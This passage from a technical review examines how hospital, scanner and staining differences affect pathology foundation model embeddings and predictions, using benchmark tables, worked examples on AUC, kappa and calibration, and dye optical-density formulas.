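| Virchow2 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| CONCH | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| H-optimus-1 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| UNI | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Hibou-L | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| DINOv2-B | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.88 |

Hibou-L was trained on more than a million slides and scored almost zero on Camelyon. Midnight-12k was trained on only 12,000, all from TCGA, and had the highest score of any encoder on TCGA 4×4 (0.90). Training on the same collection may explain part of that lead, though Phikon was also trained on TCGA and scored only 0.58.

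DINOv2-B had a far higher index than UNI on Camelyon, but nearest-neighbor classification of tumor and normal tissue was less accurate with its embeddings (92% against 98%). A high index therefore doesn't mean an encoder is good at pathology, because a model that encodes little about the hospital can score well even if it also encodes less about the tissue.

### Effects on prediction, search and clustering

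PathoROB also measures how much accuracy a classifier loses when it can learn to use the hospital as a shortcut for tissue class. Researchers train linear classifiers on embeddings while increasing the correlation between tissue class and hospital, as Kömen and colleagues did in 2024, test them on balanced data, and average the relative drop in accuracy over all levels of correlation. In one case, a classifier confidently labeled a clearly malignant tile as normal because it came from a hospital that had supplied normal tissue in training. Correcting the embeddings afterward reduced the risk of such errors but didn't eliminate it.

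A relative drop in accuracy can hide how serious the damage is. Grisi and colleagues give the example of two binary classifiers, one falling from 60% to 50% accuracy and the other from 95% to 79.2%. Both have lost about 17% of their accuracy, but the first is now no better than guessing, while the second has lost only about a third of its advantage over guessing. Grisi and colleagues therefore measured how much of this advantage was lost, again averaged over all levels of correlation.

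They applied this to four encoders that produce one embedding for a whole slide, using 1,000 prostate biopsies from a Dutch and a Swedish center. MOOZY lost 6.5% of its advantage, PRISM 7.8%, TITAN 18.9% and Prov-GigaPath 24.5%. Combining many tiles into one slide embedding evidently doesn't cancel out the hospital signature. These figures average over the whole range from no correlation to a perfect one, so losses were presumably larger in the most biased training sets.

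Image search and clustering rely directly on distances between embeddings. Kömen and colleagues used four encoders, including UNI and Virchow, to measure the distance from one tumor tile in a Camelyon slide to tiles from the same slide, from other slides at the same hospital, and from slides at the other hospital. Within the same slide, tumor tiles were closer than normal ones. But tumor tiles from the other hospital were about as far away as normal tiles from the same hospital. A search starting from this tile would find tumor on the same slide first, but would be poor at finding tumor elsewhere. This is only one tile, but the low Camelyon scores in the table show the same pattern over thousands of tiles.

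Clustering software sorts images into groups without using labels, so it can sort them by hospital. In the PathoROB team's two-dimensional maps of Camelyon embeddings, Phikon-v2's embeddings split first by hospital, while Virchow2's split first into tumor and normal tissue and then by hospital.

### Vision-language encoders on skin tumors

Some pathology assistants use vision-language encoders. In *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping*, Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo (2025) compared four of these encoders with four image-only ones. They used 621 slides of six skin tumors that even experienced pathologists find hard to tell apart. The slides came from hospitals in Valencia and Granada, which used different makes of scanner. For each slide, they averaged the tile embeddings and calculated the ratio version of the index from the 25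 nearest slides.

| Encoder | Training | Index (ratio) | Accuracy, attention-based model | Accuracy, nearest class average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | Images and text | 0.84 | 81.8% | 72.9% |
| CONCH | Images and text | 0.80 | 83.0% | 72.4% |
| Virchow2 | Images only | 0.78 | 86.8% | 77.8% |
| MUSK | Images and text | 0.69 | 81.7% | 71.9% |
| CHIEF | Images only | 0.62 | 80.8% | 62.5% |
| UNI | Images only | 0.61 | 80.8% | 68.7% |
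| PLIP | Images and text | 0.58 | 67.5% | 59.9% |
| GPFM | Images only | 0.58 | 80.9% | 62.1% |

Every encoder, including Virchow2, scored below 1, but this is only weak evidence that the hospital dominates what they encode, because 1 isn't a neutral score here. With two hospitals and six tumor types, two random slides share a hospital about 51% of the time and a tumor type only about 20% of the time. An encoder whose neighbors were random would therefore score about 0.40, and one whose neighbors always had the right tumor type, regardless of hospital, would score only about 1.9. KEEP's 0.84 is above the 0.40 expected from random neighbors, so it doesn't show that the hospital dominates its embeddings.

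A second measure suggests that KEEP mixed the two hospitals almost completely. Meseguer and colleagues compressed the slide embeddings to two dimensions and measured how clearly the hospitals formed separate clusters. A score near 0 means the clusters overlap, and a score near 1 means they are well separated. KEEP scored 0.03, CONCH 0.10, Virchow2 0.30 and PLIP 0.69, the worst of the eight models. Training with text evidently isn't enough to prevent a strong hospital signature. PLIP had the fewest training images, and they came from Twitter, which may partly explain its score.

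The image encoder in the assistant PA-LLaVA is also called PLIP, but PA-LLaVA's developers trained it on their own image-text pairs. We therefore can't infer from the skin-tumor result how strongly it separates images by hospital.

The attention-based model was 12 percentage points more accurate on average than the simpler method, which assigns a slide to the tumor type with the most similar average embedding. The difference was largest for GPFM, which had one of the lowest indexes. Learning from labeled examples apparently offsets some of the hospital's influence, though an attention-based model can also give more weight to tiles that contain tumor, which helps regardless of the hospital. Both hospitals supplied slides for training and testing, so these accuracies don't show how well either method would work at a third hospital.

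### Signatures of single slides

Every slide in PANDA-PLUS-Bench comes from Radboud hospital in the Netherlands, so differences between hospitals can't affect the results. Ebbert and Della Corte chose 2,770 tiles from nine prostate biopsies, each from a different patient. Annotators had labeled the tissue as benign or by Gleason pattern, which pathologists use to grade prostate cancer. The difference between patterns 3 and 4 can decide whether a patient gets treatment or only monitoring.

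The study tested seven encoders on nine slides. For within-slide accuracy, a nearest-neighbor classifier was trained on 80% of a slide's tiles and tested on the rest. For cross-slide accuracy, it was trained on eight slides and tested on the ninth. The study also measured how accurately a tile's slide could be identified from its embedding, where random guessing would be right 11% of the time.

| Encoder | Identifying the slide | Within-slide accuracy | Cross-slide accuracy |
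|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow | 80.7% | 71.5% | 50.8% |
| Virchow2 | 81.0% | 71.8% | 47.2% |
| UNI | 84.6% | 76.7% | 51.9% |
| UNI2 | 85.0% | 71.5% | 47.6% |
| Phikon | 84.6% | 74.6% | 47.7% |
| Phikon-v2 | 85.0% | 72.2% | 47.2% |
| HistoEncoder | 90.3% | 79.6% | 59.7% |

Virchow2, the only encoder to score above 1 in de Jong and colleagues' test, tied for the lowest cross-slide accuracy. More than half of the 50 nearest neighbors of its tiles came from the same slide. HistoEncoder, trained only on prostate tissue, had the strongest slide signature but also the best cross-slide accuracy. But it received larger tiles than the other encoders, so its specialized training may not explain all of its lead.

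Virchow2's embeddings scored 47.2% in the cross-slide test, barely better than labeling every tile as pattern 4. Going by the published tile counts, that rule would be right about 46% of the time on average. The slides also contain very different mixtures of patterns, which makes the test harder even for an encoder with no slide signature.

Some of this probably reflects the tissue itself rather than staining and scanning, because each slide came from a different patient and tissue from one person has real features in common. Tiles from the same small biopsy should look alike even with perfectly standardized preparation. The embeddings still identified the slide after all color was removed, which fits either explanation. Separating the two would require a second slide of the same tissue, prepared differently, which Ebbert and Della Corte did not have.

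### How neighbors and classes affect the score

The result depends on how many neighbors researchers count, more for some data sets than for others. On de Jong and colleagues' TCGA tiles, the number made little difference to the main finding, because the hospital had more influence than the cancer type throughout the nearest 200 neighbors for every encoder except Virchow2.

The index is harder to interpret on Camelyon. PathoROB finds the number of neighbors that best predicts tissue class for each encoder, then uses the median for all of them. Grisi and colleagues found a median of 11 for Camelyon, compared with 61 for Tolkach ESCA and 71 for TCGA 4×4. But 86% to 93% of those 11 neighbors shared both tissue class and hospital with the tile, and the index excludes such neighbors. Depending on the encoder, only 10% to 46% of tiles had any neighbor that counted. UNI's score of 0.11 is based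 on about a tenth of its tiles, and the tiles that count differ for each encoder.

Grisi and colleagues proposed a distance-based measure that includes every tile. For each tile, they find the five nearest tiles that share only its tissue type and the five nearest that share only its hospital, however far away these are. If the average distances to these two groups are T and H, respectively, the tile's margin is (H − T)/(H + T). With T = 0.2 and H = 0.3, the margin is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. A positive margin means the same tissue from another hospital is closer than different tissue from the same hospital.

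On Camelyon, the median margin was positive for 13 of the 20 encoders, ranging from −0.44 for Hibou-L to 0.20 for Virchow2 and CONCH. Ranking the encoders by median margin gave almost the same order as ranking them by the index (rank correlation 0.95), so the missing tiles hadn't seriously distorted the comparison. But even the two encoders with the highest median failed on many tiles. The margin was zero or negative on about 13% of tiles with Virchow2 and 23% with CONCH. In all three data sets, the average margin of the worst tenth of tiles was negative for every encoder.

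The choice of classes matters at least as much. UNI scored 0.11 when the classes were tumor and normal lymph node, 0.67 for four cancer types and 0.88 for six esophageal tissues. The data sets also differ in their hospitals and in the number of neighbors, so the classes can't account for the whole spread. But it makes sense that they matter, because a small difference in stain can put a tile of the wrong class closer than one of the right class when the two classes look alike, while tiles from very different classes stay far apart even if they come from the same laboratory.

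The prostate biopsy results support the same conclusion. When the labels were benign and cancer, one of the four whole-slide encoders, PRISM, had a positive median margin. When the labels were six grade groups, all four had negative median margins. Grisi and colleagues used a larger set of biopsies for the six-group test, so the finer labels may not be the only cause of the difference.

The hospital label also covers several kinds of variation. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) lists staining, scanners, surgical techniques and laboratory protocols as sources of differences between centers. A laboratory can't tell from a low index which of these to fix.

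### Can a linear classifier ignore the hospital?

The distance between two embeddings depends on every difference between them, but a linear classifier can give some of those differences no weight. In principle, it can therefore ignore a hospital signature that dominates the distances.

Suppose an embedding has two numbers. The first is 0 for hospital A and 10 for hospital B. The second is 2 for tumor and 0 for normal tissue. A tumor tile from A is 2 units from normal tissue at A and 10 units from tumor at B. If the score counts enough neighbors to include some normal tissue from A but no tumor from B, the PathoROB score would be 0. The rule "call it tumor if the second number is above 1" still classifies every tile correctly. A linear classifier can learn this rule if its training data contain both tissues from both hospitals.

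If all the training tumors come from hospital A and all the normal tiles from hospital B, either number separates the classes perfectly. A classifier that maximizes the gap between the classes will rely mostly on the first number, which differs by 10, so it will label normal tissue from hospital A as tumor.

In Kömen and colleagues' 2024 experiment, the hospital strongly influenced the distances between encoder embeddings. Linear classifiers trained on those embeddings still recognized tumors well when the training data were balanced, but failed when each hospital supplied only one class.

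Most real training sets are somewhere in between, and the index is informative for them. Grisi and colleagues trained linear classifiers on tile embeddings from 20 encoders, using increasingly biased data. Encoders with higher median margins lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 across the three data sets. The correlations for PathoROB's index were almost as high, at 0.86 to 0.92. On hospitals absent from the training data, the correlations for the margin were lower, at 0.64 to 0.85, probably because those hospitals differ in other ways too.

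This is consistent with the earlier finding that a signature's strength is a poor guide to its harm, because the two results measure strength differently. A trained probe can find even a faint signature, so nearly every encoder looks bad, whereas a nearest-neighbor test identifies the hospital easily only when the signature has a large effect on distances. On Camelyon, the nearest-neighbor test's accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.95 with the robustness index, so the index adds little to this test for ranking encoders.

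There is also some evidence that differences between hospitals can have little effect on trained models' predictions in ordinary clinical data. In *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination*, Vanchhay, Hussain and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognize malignant stomach slides from four of five Korean hospitals and tested them on the fifth, using 5,036 slides in all. They then subtracted each hospital's average embedding from its tiles' embeddings, which in the two-number example would remove most of the difference between hospitals. For their own model, the average AUC rose only from 0.820 to 0.827, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Between 29% and 49% of the slides at each hospital were malignant, so information about the hospital would have been of little use in predicting the diagnosis.

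However, AUC can miss one kind of harm. Vanchhay and colleagues calculated it separately for each hospital, so it depends only on how a model ranks that hospital's slides. If the hospital's stain raises every slide's malignancy score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but more healthy patients' slides may cross the threshold for a positive result.

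## What changes when the same slide is scanned on a different machine?

A uniform rise or fall in a model's scores is hard to detect by comparing hospitals, because their patients differ as well as their stains. If scores are higher at one hospital, the patients there may be sicker. Rescanning the same slides on another machine avoids this problem because the tissue, its thickness, the dye and the coverslip all stay the same. A systematic difference between the two images therefore has to come from the scanning.

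Thiringer and colleagues used 384 breast cancer slides, one per patient, from Södersjukhuset, a hospital in Stockholm. They scanned every slide on five devices: a Philips Ultra Fast Scanner, a Grundium Ocus20, a Grundium Ocus40 and two Hamamatsu NanoZoomer-XRs. They call the 1,920 images CHIME Multiscanner. They ran 14 frozen encoders on the images, 13 trained on pathology images and one, a ResNet, trained on everyday photographs.

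The two NanoZoomers are the control. Even two scans from the same model of scanner are never identical, because the slide sits a little differently and the machine measures focus again. Comparing the two NanoZoomers shows how much these small differences affect an encoder. Any further difference between a NanoZoomer and another scanner, such as the Philips, must come from the make or model. By eye, tiles from the two NanoZoomers were indistinguishable, while the Ocus40 and the Philips differed clearly in color.

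Thiringer and colleagues resampled all the images so that every tile covered the same area of tissue, whatever the scanner's magnification. They also kept blurred tiles, because their blur filter would have removed different tiles for different scanners. The scanners still differed in several other ways at once, such as color response and compression, so the experiment can't show which of these differences affect an encoder.

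### How far the embeddings move

For each scan, Thiringer and colleagues averaged the tile embeddings into one embedding for the slide. Their simplest measure of change is the cosine distance between two embeddings a and b of the same slide:

D = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here |a| is the length of a. The distance D is 0 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. For the two-number embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), a · b is 24 and both lengths are 5, so D is 1 − 24/25, or 0.04.

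The nearest-neighbor match rate tests whether a slide is still recognizable after rescanning. For each slide on the first scanner, the software finds the closest of the 384 embeddings from the second scanner and checks whether it belongs to the same slide:

Match rate = (slides whose closest match is the same slide) / 384

Between the two NanoZoomers, the match rate was nearly perfect for every encoder. Between the Ocus20 and the Philips, it was 81.8% for CONCHv1.5, the successor to CONCH, and 25.8% for Phikon-v2, compared with about 0.3% for guessing. With Phikon-v2, about 285 of the 384 tumors were more similar to another patient's tumor than to the same tumor scanned on the other machine.

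Neighborhood consistency is stricter, because it involves all five scanners at once. For each scanner, the software lists a slide's nearest neighbors among the other patients' slides. The consistency is the fraction of neighbors that appear on all five lists, so if each list has ten slides and four are on every list, it is 0.4. CONCH, CONCHv1.5 and H0-mini, a small encoder trained to imitate H-optimus-0, had the highest values. Virchow, Virchow2 and Phikon-v2 had the lowest. Virchow's embeddings even separated the two NanoZoomers slightly, which suggests that they reflect differences between individual scanners of the same model.

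Virchow2 did poorly on CHIME even though it did better than almost any other encoder on the robustness index. The index only requires a tile's neighbors to have the same type of tissue, such as tumor. Every slide in CHIME shows breast cancer, so the encoder has to preserve much finer differences between one patient's tumor and another's. An encoder can therefore separate tumor from normal tissue reliably across scanners and still mix up individual tumors.

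### Why a small distance can mislead

Of the 14 encoders, the ResNet had the smallest cosine distances between scans of the same slide, but its match rate was near the bottom. It places all slides close together, whichever patient they come from, so a small distance between two scans of one slide is not enough to show that it is stable.

Suppose one encoder places different patients' slides an average cosine distance of 0.02 apart, and rescanning moves a slide by 0.01. For a second encoder, these distances are 0.40 and 0.10. Rescanning moves a slide a tenth as far with the first encoder as with the second, but that is half the average distance between patients, compared with a quarter for the second.

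A test on a different data set shows the same problem in a pathology encoder. PLISM is a public collection of 46 types of human tissue, stained with 13 H&E recipes and scanned on seven machines. In *Distilling foundation models for robust and efficient models in digital pathology*, Filiot, Dop and colleagues cut each of the 91 resulting images into 16,278 tiles at matching positions. For pairs of scans with the same stain, they checked how often a tile's counterpart from the other scanner was among its ten closest tiles from both scans. The table gives medians over the pairs. Cosine similarity is 1 minus cosine distance, so higher values mean closer matches.

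| Encoder | Cosine similarity between scanners | Counterpart among the ten closest |
|---|---|---|
| H0-mini | 0.92 | 86% |
| CONCH | 0.93 | 75% |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.85 | 74% |
| Virchow2 | 0.88 | 61% |
| UNI | 0.76 | 53% |
| Phikon | 0.81 | 13% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.72 | 6% |
| PLIP | 0.92 | 5% |

PLIP and H0-mini score the same on similarity, but H0-mini finds the counterpart in 86% of cases and PLIP in only 5%. Filiot and colleagues, who ranked H0-mini first, also developed it, so the ranking deserves some caution. But H0-mini and CONCH also rank near the top, and Phikon-v2 at the bottom, on CHIME, which other researchers collected.

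### The same ranking with different diagnoses

A shift in the embeddings matters clinically only if it changes a prediction. Thiringer and colleagues trained attention-based aggregators on breast cancer slides from TCGA and tested them on all five versions of the CHIME slides. The models predicted three routine biomarkers (the hormone receptors ER and PR, and HER2) and the tumor's grade, a score from 1 to 3 for how abnormal the cancer looks. There were two grading tasks, one distinguishing grade 1 from grade 3 and the other covering all three grades. For each encoder and task, the researchers trained ten models on different random splits of the data.

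AUC was similar on all five scanners for most tasks, though it was somewhat lower for grade predictions on the Ocus20 with most encoders. Judged by AUC alone, changing the scanner appears to do little harm.

The predicted classes were less stable. Thiringer and colleagues treated the five scanners as five raters who each give a patient a label, and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

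P is the observed agreement between pairs of raters, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means the scanner never changes the label, and 0 means the scanners agree no more often than they would by chance. Kappa ranged from about 0.4 for Phikon-v2 on HER2 to 0.85 for CONCHv1.5 on ER.

When positives are rare, two scanners can agree on a high percentage of patients and still have a kappa of 0.4. Only 8.8% of the CHIME patients with a known HER2 status were positive. If a model called 9% of slides positive on each scanner, a kappa of 0.4 would mean that the scanners agreed on about 90% of patients, but fewer than half of the slides called positive on one scanner would also be called positive on the other. The second figure is more relevant for a test that helps to choose a treatment.

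AUC doesn't change when a different scanner shifts a model's predicted probabilities but leaves the ranking of patients the same. In a hypothetical example, a model estimates the probability that a tumor is grade 3, and switching to the second scanner cuts every patient's predicted odds to a third of their original value.

| Patient | Grade 3? | Probability, scanner 1 | Probability, scanner 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
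| A | Yes | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| B | Yes | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| C | Yes | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| D | No | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| E | Yes | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| F | No | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| G | No | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| H | No | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The model ranks the patients in the same order in both columns. Of the 16 possible pairs of one grade 3 patient and one other patient, it ranks 15 correctly (the exception is E and D), so the AUC is 0.94 on both scanners. Suppose, though, that the hospital uses the model to report grade 3 whenever the probability is above 0.5. On scanner 1, the model reports A, B, C and D, which finds three of the four grade 3 tumors and raises one false alarm. On scanner 2, it reports only A and B, so it misses patient C's tumor but no longer raises a false alarm for patient D. Accuracy is six out of eight on both scanners, so neither of these usual summary figures shows that the model misses one grade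 3 tumor on scanner 1 and two on scanner 2.

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 70% of patients given a probability of 0.7 have the condition. The patients are the same on both scanners, so if the probabilities differ systematically, the model can't be well calibrated on both. A threshold of 0.25 on scanner 2 would reproduce the scanner 1 decisions exactly, but the hospital would have to know that the threshold needed to change.

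To look for such shifts, Thiringer and colleagues plotted each slide's predicted probability on one scanner against that on another. If a model were perfectly stable, all the points would lie on the diagonal. The points for the two NanoZoomers were close to it, but for most other pairs of scanners, a smoothed curve through the points deviated systematically from the diagonal. The size of the deviation varied between encoders. H0-mini was very stable by the distance-based measures, but its predictions of grade 3 shifted clearly between a NanoZoomer and the Ocus20, while those of CONCHv1.5 shifted less.

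The structure of the embeddings may explain why the shift is often so regular. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* reports that H-optimus-0's embeddings of PLISM tiles form a cloud of much the same shape for every scanner, but in a different position. A change of scanner therefore acts roughly like the constant shift d between hospitals described earlier, and a linear classifier adds the same number, w · d, to every patient's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). In the example above, w · d is −ln 3, or about −1.1. Attention-based aggregators are not linear, and a scanner can also change which tiles get the most weight, so real shifts are less regular.

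In *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026) tested how much of the performance lost on a new scanner they could recover by adding one constant to all of a model's log-odds. Their models classify cells as mitotic figures, which are dividing cells, or as lookalikes. They trained small networks to imitate large pathology encoders on images from two scanners, then tested them on a third. On one Hamamatsu scanner, a small network called only 21% of the cells mitotic at its fixed threshold, when 35% were. Adding the constant raised the average F1, a score that combines missed cells and false alarms, from 0.725 to 0.762 for one network and from 0.765 to 0.801 for another. This worked as well as choosing the threshold using the new scanner's correct labels. The best large model scored 0.814, so the wrong threshold explained only part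 of the small networks' shortfall, and a larger part for the second network than for the first. The three scanners had imaged different patients' slides, so some of the loss may not be due to the scanner.

A pathology assistant doesn't normally display a probability, but it usually gives the answer its language model scores highest, which works much like a fixed threshold. A change of scanner could therefore flip its answer in the same way. None of these experiments included an assistant, so this is an inference from how assistants work.

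### Other studies that rescanned slides

Several groups have scanned the same slides on multiple machines. They agree that the scanner clearly affects the embeddings, but they agree less about how often this changes a prediction.

Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *SCORPION*, scanned 48 slides on five machines and cut out ten regions from each slide, which gave 2,400 aligned images. They plotted the images' colors, and the features that an ordinary ResNet extracted from them, without matching images of the same tissue. The scanners overlapped so much that they seemed to differ little. The team then subtracted one scanner's values from the other scanners' values for the same region, and the scanners separated cleanly in the ResNet's features. Tissue varies so much from place to place that it hides the scanner's effect unless the comparison holds the tissue fixed, so a study that scans different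 slides on each machine can easily miss the effect.

Ryu and colleagues trained a network to outline cancer and the supporting tissue around it, then compared its outlines of the same region on different scanners. They measured agreement with the Dice score, which is 100 for identical outlines and 0 for no overlap. Without special training for robustness, the score averaged about 85 across the ten pairs of scanners and was about 76 for the worst pair. They didn't test any pathology encoders.

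In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) scanned 323 lung cancer specimens on six machines and used pathology encoders to predict whether each tumor had a mutation in the EGFR gene. To measure how much the predictions varied, they divided the standard deviation of each specimen's log-odds across the scanners by the absolute value of the mean. Averaged over the 224 test specimens, this ratio ranged from 0.324 for H-optimus-0 to 0.450 for Prov-GigaPath. Switching one scanner between 40× and 20× had much less effect, with ratios from 0.116 to 0.174, so magnification alone evidently doesn't explain the effect of changing machines.

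Those results agree with Thiringer and colleagues' finding that scores depend on the scanner, but the measure is hard to translate into changed diagnoses. It divides by each specimen's mean log-odds, which is close to zero when the predicted probability is near 0.5, so a few such specimens can dominate the average. Another common method, mapping embeddings in two dimensions, can miss variation between scanners. In UNI's map the scanners appeared well mixed, but its predictions varied between scanners by 0.401, more than those of Phikon or H-optimus-0.

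The largest of these studies had about 2,850 patients from a British trial of chemotherapy for colorectal cancer. Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models for computational pathology*, scanned one slide per patient on up to five machines in Oslo. A linear probe trained on slides from another trial identified the scanner with at least 98.6% accuracy for all eight encoders, so a scanner affects an encoder's features in much the same way from one set of patients to the next.

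They also trained models to predict whether a patient would have a good or poor outcome. Two images from the same patient received the same classification about 75% of the time with Hibou-L, 82% with Phikon-v2 and 85% to 91% with the other six encoders. These figures slightly confound the scanner's effect with other differences, because most patients also had a sixth image, of a different section that a British laboratory had cut, stained and scanned. Of the 15 pairs among six images, ten compare scans of the same slide and five involve this other section. The models were trained on slides from two makes of scanner, but this evidently wasn't enough to make their predictions stable.

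*Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) reported more reassuring results for models that graded the same prostate slides scanned on Hamamatsu, Leica and Grundium machines. Average agreement between scanners, measured by quadratically weighted kappa, was 0.905 for a model that used UNI, 0.929 for one that used Virchow2, and 0.956 for a model built specifically for the task. Most slides received the same grade on all three scanners, and most of the others differed by one grade group. Quadratically weighted kappa penalizes such small differences only lightly, so these values can't be compared directly with the Fleiss' kappa values for CHIME. Even a difference of one grade group can matter, since the change from grade group 1 to 2 marks the appearance of Gleason pattern 4.

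Another example is MSIntuit, a tool that screens colorectal cancers for a defect in DNA repair. *Validation of MSIntuit as an AI-based pre-screening tool for MSI detection* compares its results for the same slides scanned on a Roche and a Philips machine. The AUC was 0.88 on both, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.98. The scores also differed by only 0.01 on average, so there was almost no overall shift. The high correlation alone wouldn't rule out the problem in the worked example, since adding a constant to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. Two other methods in the comparison had correlations of 0.82 and 0.70 between the same two scanners.

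Task difficulty probably explains part of the disagreement. A pathologist can see the features that determine a prostate grade, so a model should have strong evidence for most slides, and a small shift in its scores will move few of them across a boundary. The tissue shows much weaker signs of survival or EGFR mutations. Henriksen and colleagues found that their ordinary survival models gave many patients high scores within a narrow range, where a small shift could reclassify a lot of them. However, MSIntuit predicts a molecular defect and is still stable, so hard tasks don't always lead to instability.

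### Why were the CONCH encoders more stable?

CONCH and CONCHv1.5 ranked among the best encoders in CHIME on every embedding measure, and their predictions agreed best across scanners on four of the five tasks, all except HER2. The UNI and H-optimus encoders tended to have higher AUCs, but the differences were within the margin of error.

Stable encoders can also be accurate. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly-supervised computational pathology* (2024) compared 19 encoders on 31 tasks and found that CONCH and Virchow2 performed best. In Carloni and colleagues' study, H-optimus-0 had both the highest AUC for EGFR mutations and the most stable scores.

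Thiringer and colleagues think the most likely reason for CONCH's stability is the diversity of its training images, which came with their captions from figures in published papers. The large image-only encoders were trained on far more slides, but from fewer sources. According to *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2025), Virchow2's slides all came from a single cancer center and Prov-GigaPath's from one American health system. Bioptimus states that the million slides used to train H-optimus-1 came from only three types of scanner. An encoder trained on so few types may still be sensitive to a new one, however many slides it has seen. The limited variety of sources would also explain why newer and larger encoders were not consistently more stable than their predecessors.

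CONCHv1.5 also fits this explanation. Its developers started from UNI's trained weights and continued training with images and text. UNI had some of the largest cosine distances between scanners and CONCHv1.5 had some of the smallest, so the improvement must have come from the second stage of training, not the network's design. However, that stage introduced both new images and a new objective, matching images to text. Captions usually describe the tissue and not the scanner, so learning to match images to captions could by itself train an encoder to ignore scanner differences. Thiringer and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the effects of the new images from those of the new objective.

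Results from other encoders count against both explanations, at least in their simple forms. PLIP also learned from varied captioned images, yet it almost never found the right tile in PLISM. It had far fewer of these images than CONCH, so quantity may matter too. Filiot and colleagues trained H0-mini without captions on the same 6,093 TCGA slides as Phikon, with a network of about the same size, but H0-mini found the matching tile 86% of the time and Phikon 13%. The difference must therefore come from how the encoders were trained, including what H0-mini learned from its much larger teacher. Two older encoders in CHIME, CTransPath and RetCCL, also performed differently despite having similar amounts of public training data. CTransPath's predictions were among the most consistent and RetCCL's among the least. Thiringer and colleagues attribute this to the design of the networks, though the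 training methods differed too.

The advantage of the CONCH encoders also doesn't extend reliably to other data. *Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts* (Gustafsson and Rantalainen, 2024) trained models to grade prostate biopsies from a Dutch hospital and tested them on Swedish biopsies, which differed in both laboratory preparation and scanner. Every encoder did much worse on the Swedish slides. CONCHv1.5 was among the most robust, but CONCH was among the weakest, and H0-mini had no clear advantage over H-optimus-0. Gustafsson and Rantalainen, who also worked on the CHIME study, conclude that their results don't consistently support the idea that varied image-caption pairs make an encoder robust. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of sarcomas, ran a smaller test on three scanners and found that CONCHv1.5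 lost accuracy when the training and test scanners differed, while the newer version of UNI stayed about as accurate.

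## How much does a change of staining alone alter the result?

The stain's effect is harder to isolate than the scanner's, because a laboratory can scan a slide repeatedly but normally stains it only once. Researchers either cut neighboring slices from one block of tissue and have them stained separately, or use software to recolor the image of a single slide. Recoloring leaves the tissue unchanged, but it's only as realistic as the software's model of how dyes absorb light.

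### From dye to color

A thin layer of dye absorbs a fixed fraction of the light that enters it, and the next layer absorbs the same fraction of what remains. The light therefore falls off exponentially as the amount of dye increases. Taking a logarithm gives a quantity that rises in proportion to the dye, called the optical density:

OD = −log₁₀(I / I₀)

Here I is a pixel's value in one color channel and I₀ is the value for clear glass, typically 255. The optical density is 1 where the slide lets through a tenth of the light and 2 where it lets through a hundredth.

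The densities of different dyes add up. Each dye has a color vector s, which lists how strongly it absorbs red, green and blue light, so a pixel with an amount c of each dye has the density

OD = c(H) · s(H) + c(E) · s(E)

where H stands for hematoxylin and E for eosin. Ji, Oshima and colleagues (2024), in *Transformation from hematoxylin-and-eosin staining to Ki-67 immunohistochemistry digital staining images*, use a standard pair of vectors: (0.651, 0.701, 0.290) for hematoxylin and (0.070, 0.991, 0.110) for eosin. Hematoxylin absorbs red and green but lets most of the blue through, which makes it look blue-purple. Eosin absorbs almost nothing but green, which makes it look pink.

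Take a pixel inside a nucleus, with 0.5 units of hematoxylin and 0.2 of eosin, and raise the hematoxylin by 20%, to 0.6.

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density from hematoxylin | 0.326 | 0.351 | 0.145 |
| Density from eosin | 0.014 | 0.198 | 0.022 |
| Total density | 0.340 | 0.549 | 0.167 |
| Pixel value, 255 × 10^(−OD) | 117 | 72 | 174 |
| Total density with 20% more hematoxylin | 0.405 | 0.619 | 0.196 |
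| New pixel value | 100 | 61 | 162 |

Extra hematoxylin turns the nucleus a darker purple. A neighboring pixel that contains only eosin doesn't change, so the contrast between nuclei and their surroundings also increases.

A 20% increase is large for one laboratory but not extreme. *Color standardization and optimization in whole slide imaging* describes a restaining experiment by Gray and colleagues that found an average difference of about 8% between days in the ratio of the two dyes. *Quantitative assessment of H&E staining for pathology* reports that dye uptake rises roughly linearly with time, so leaving a slide in the hematoxylin about 20% longer should increase uptake by a similar percentage.

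A thicker section can produce almost the same color as extra hematoxylin. If the section is 20% thicker, light passes through 20% more of both dyes, and the pixel above becomes (100, 56, 161). The difference is visible in the pink tissue, which also darkens in the thicker section.

Software can reverse the calculation to recover the amount of each dye from a pixel's color. There are three color channels and only two dyes, so it adds a third vector for any remaining color. To simulate a different stain, it separates the dyes, changes their amounts or color vectors, and recombines them.

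The result depends on using the right vectors. Ji and colleagues warn that the standard ones may not suit every slide, because the chemistry and staining time affect a dye's color. The Macenko method therefore estimates the vectors from the slide itself. Each pixel's density is a mixture of two vectors, so the densities lie close to a plane. The method finds this plane and then the two dye directions within it.

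### Testing 306 models on four simulated stains

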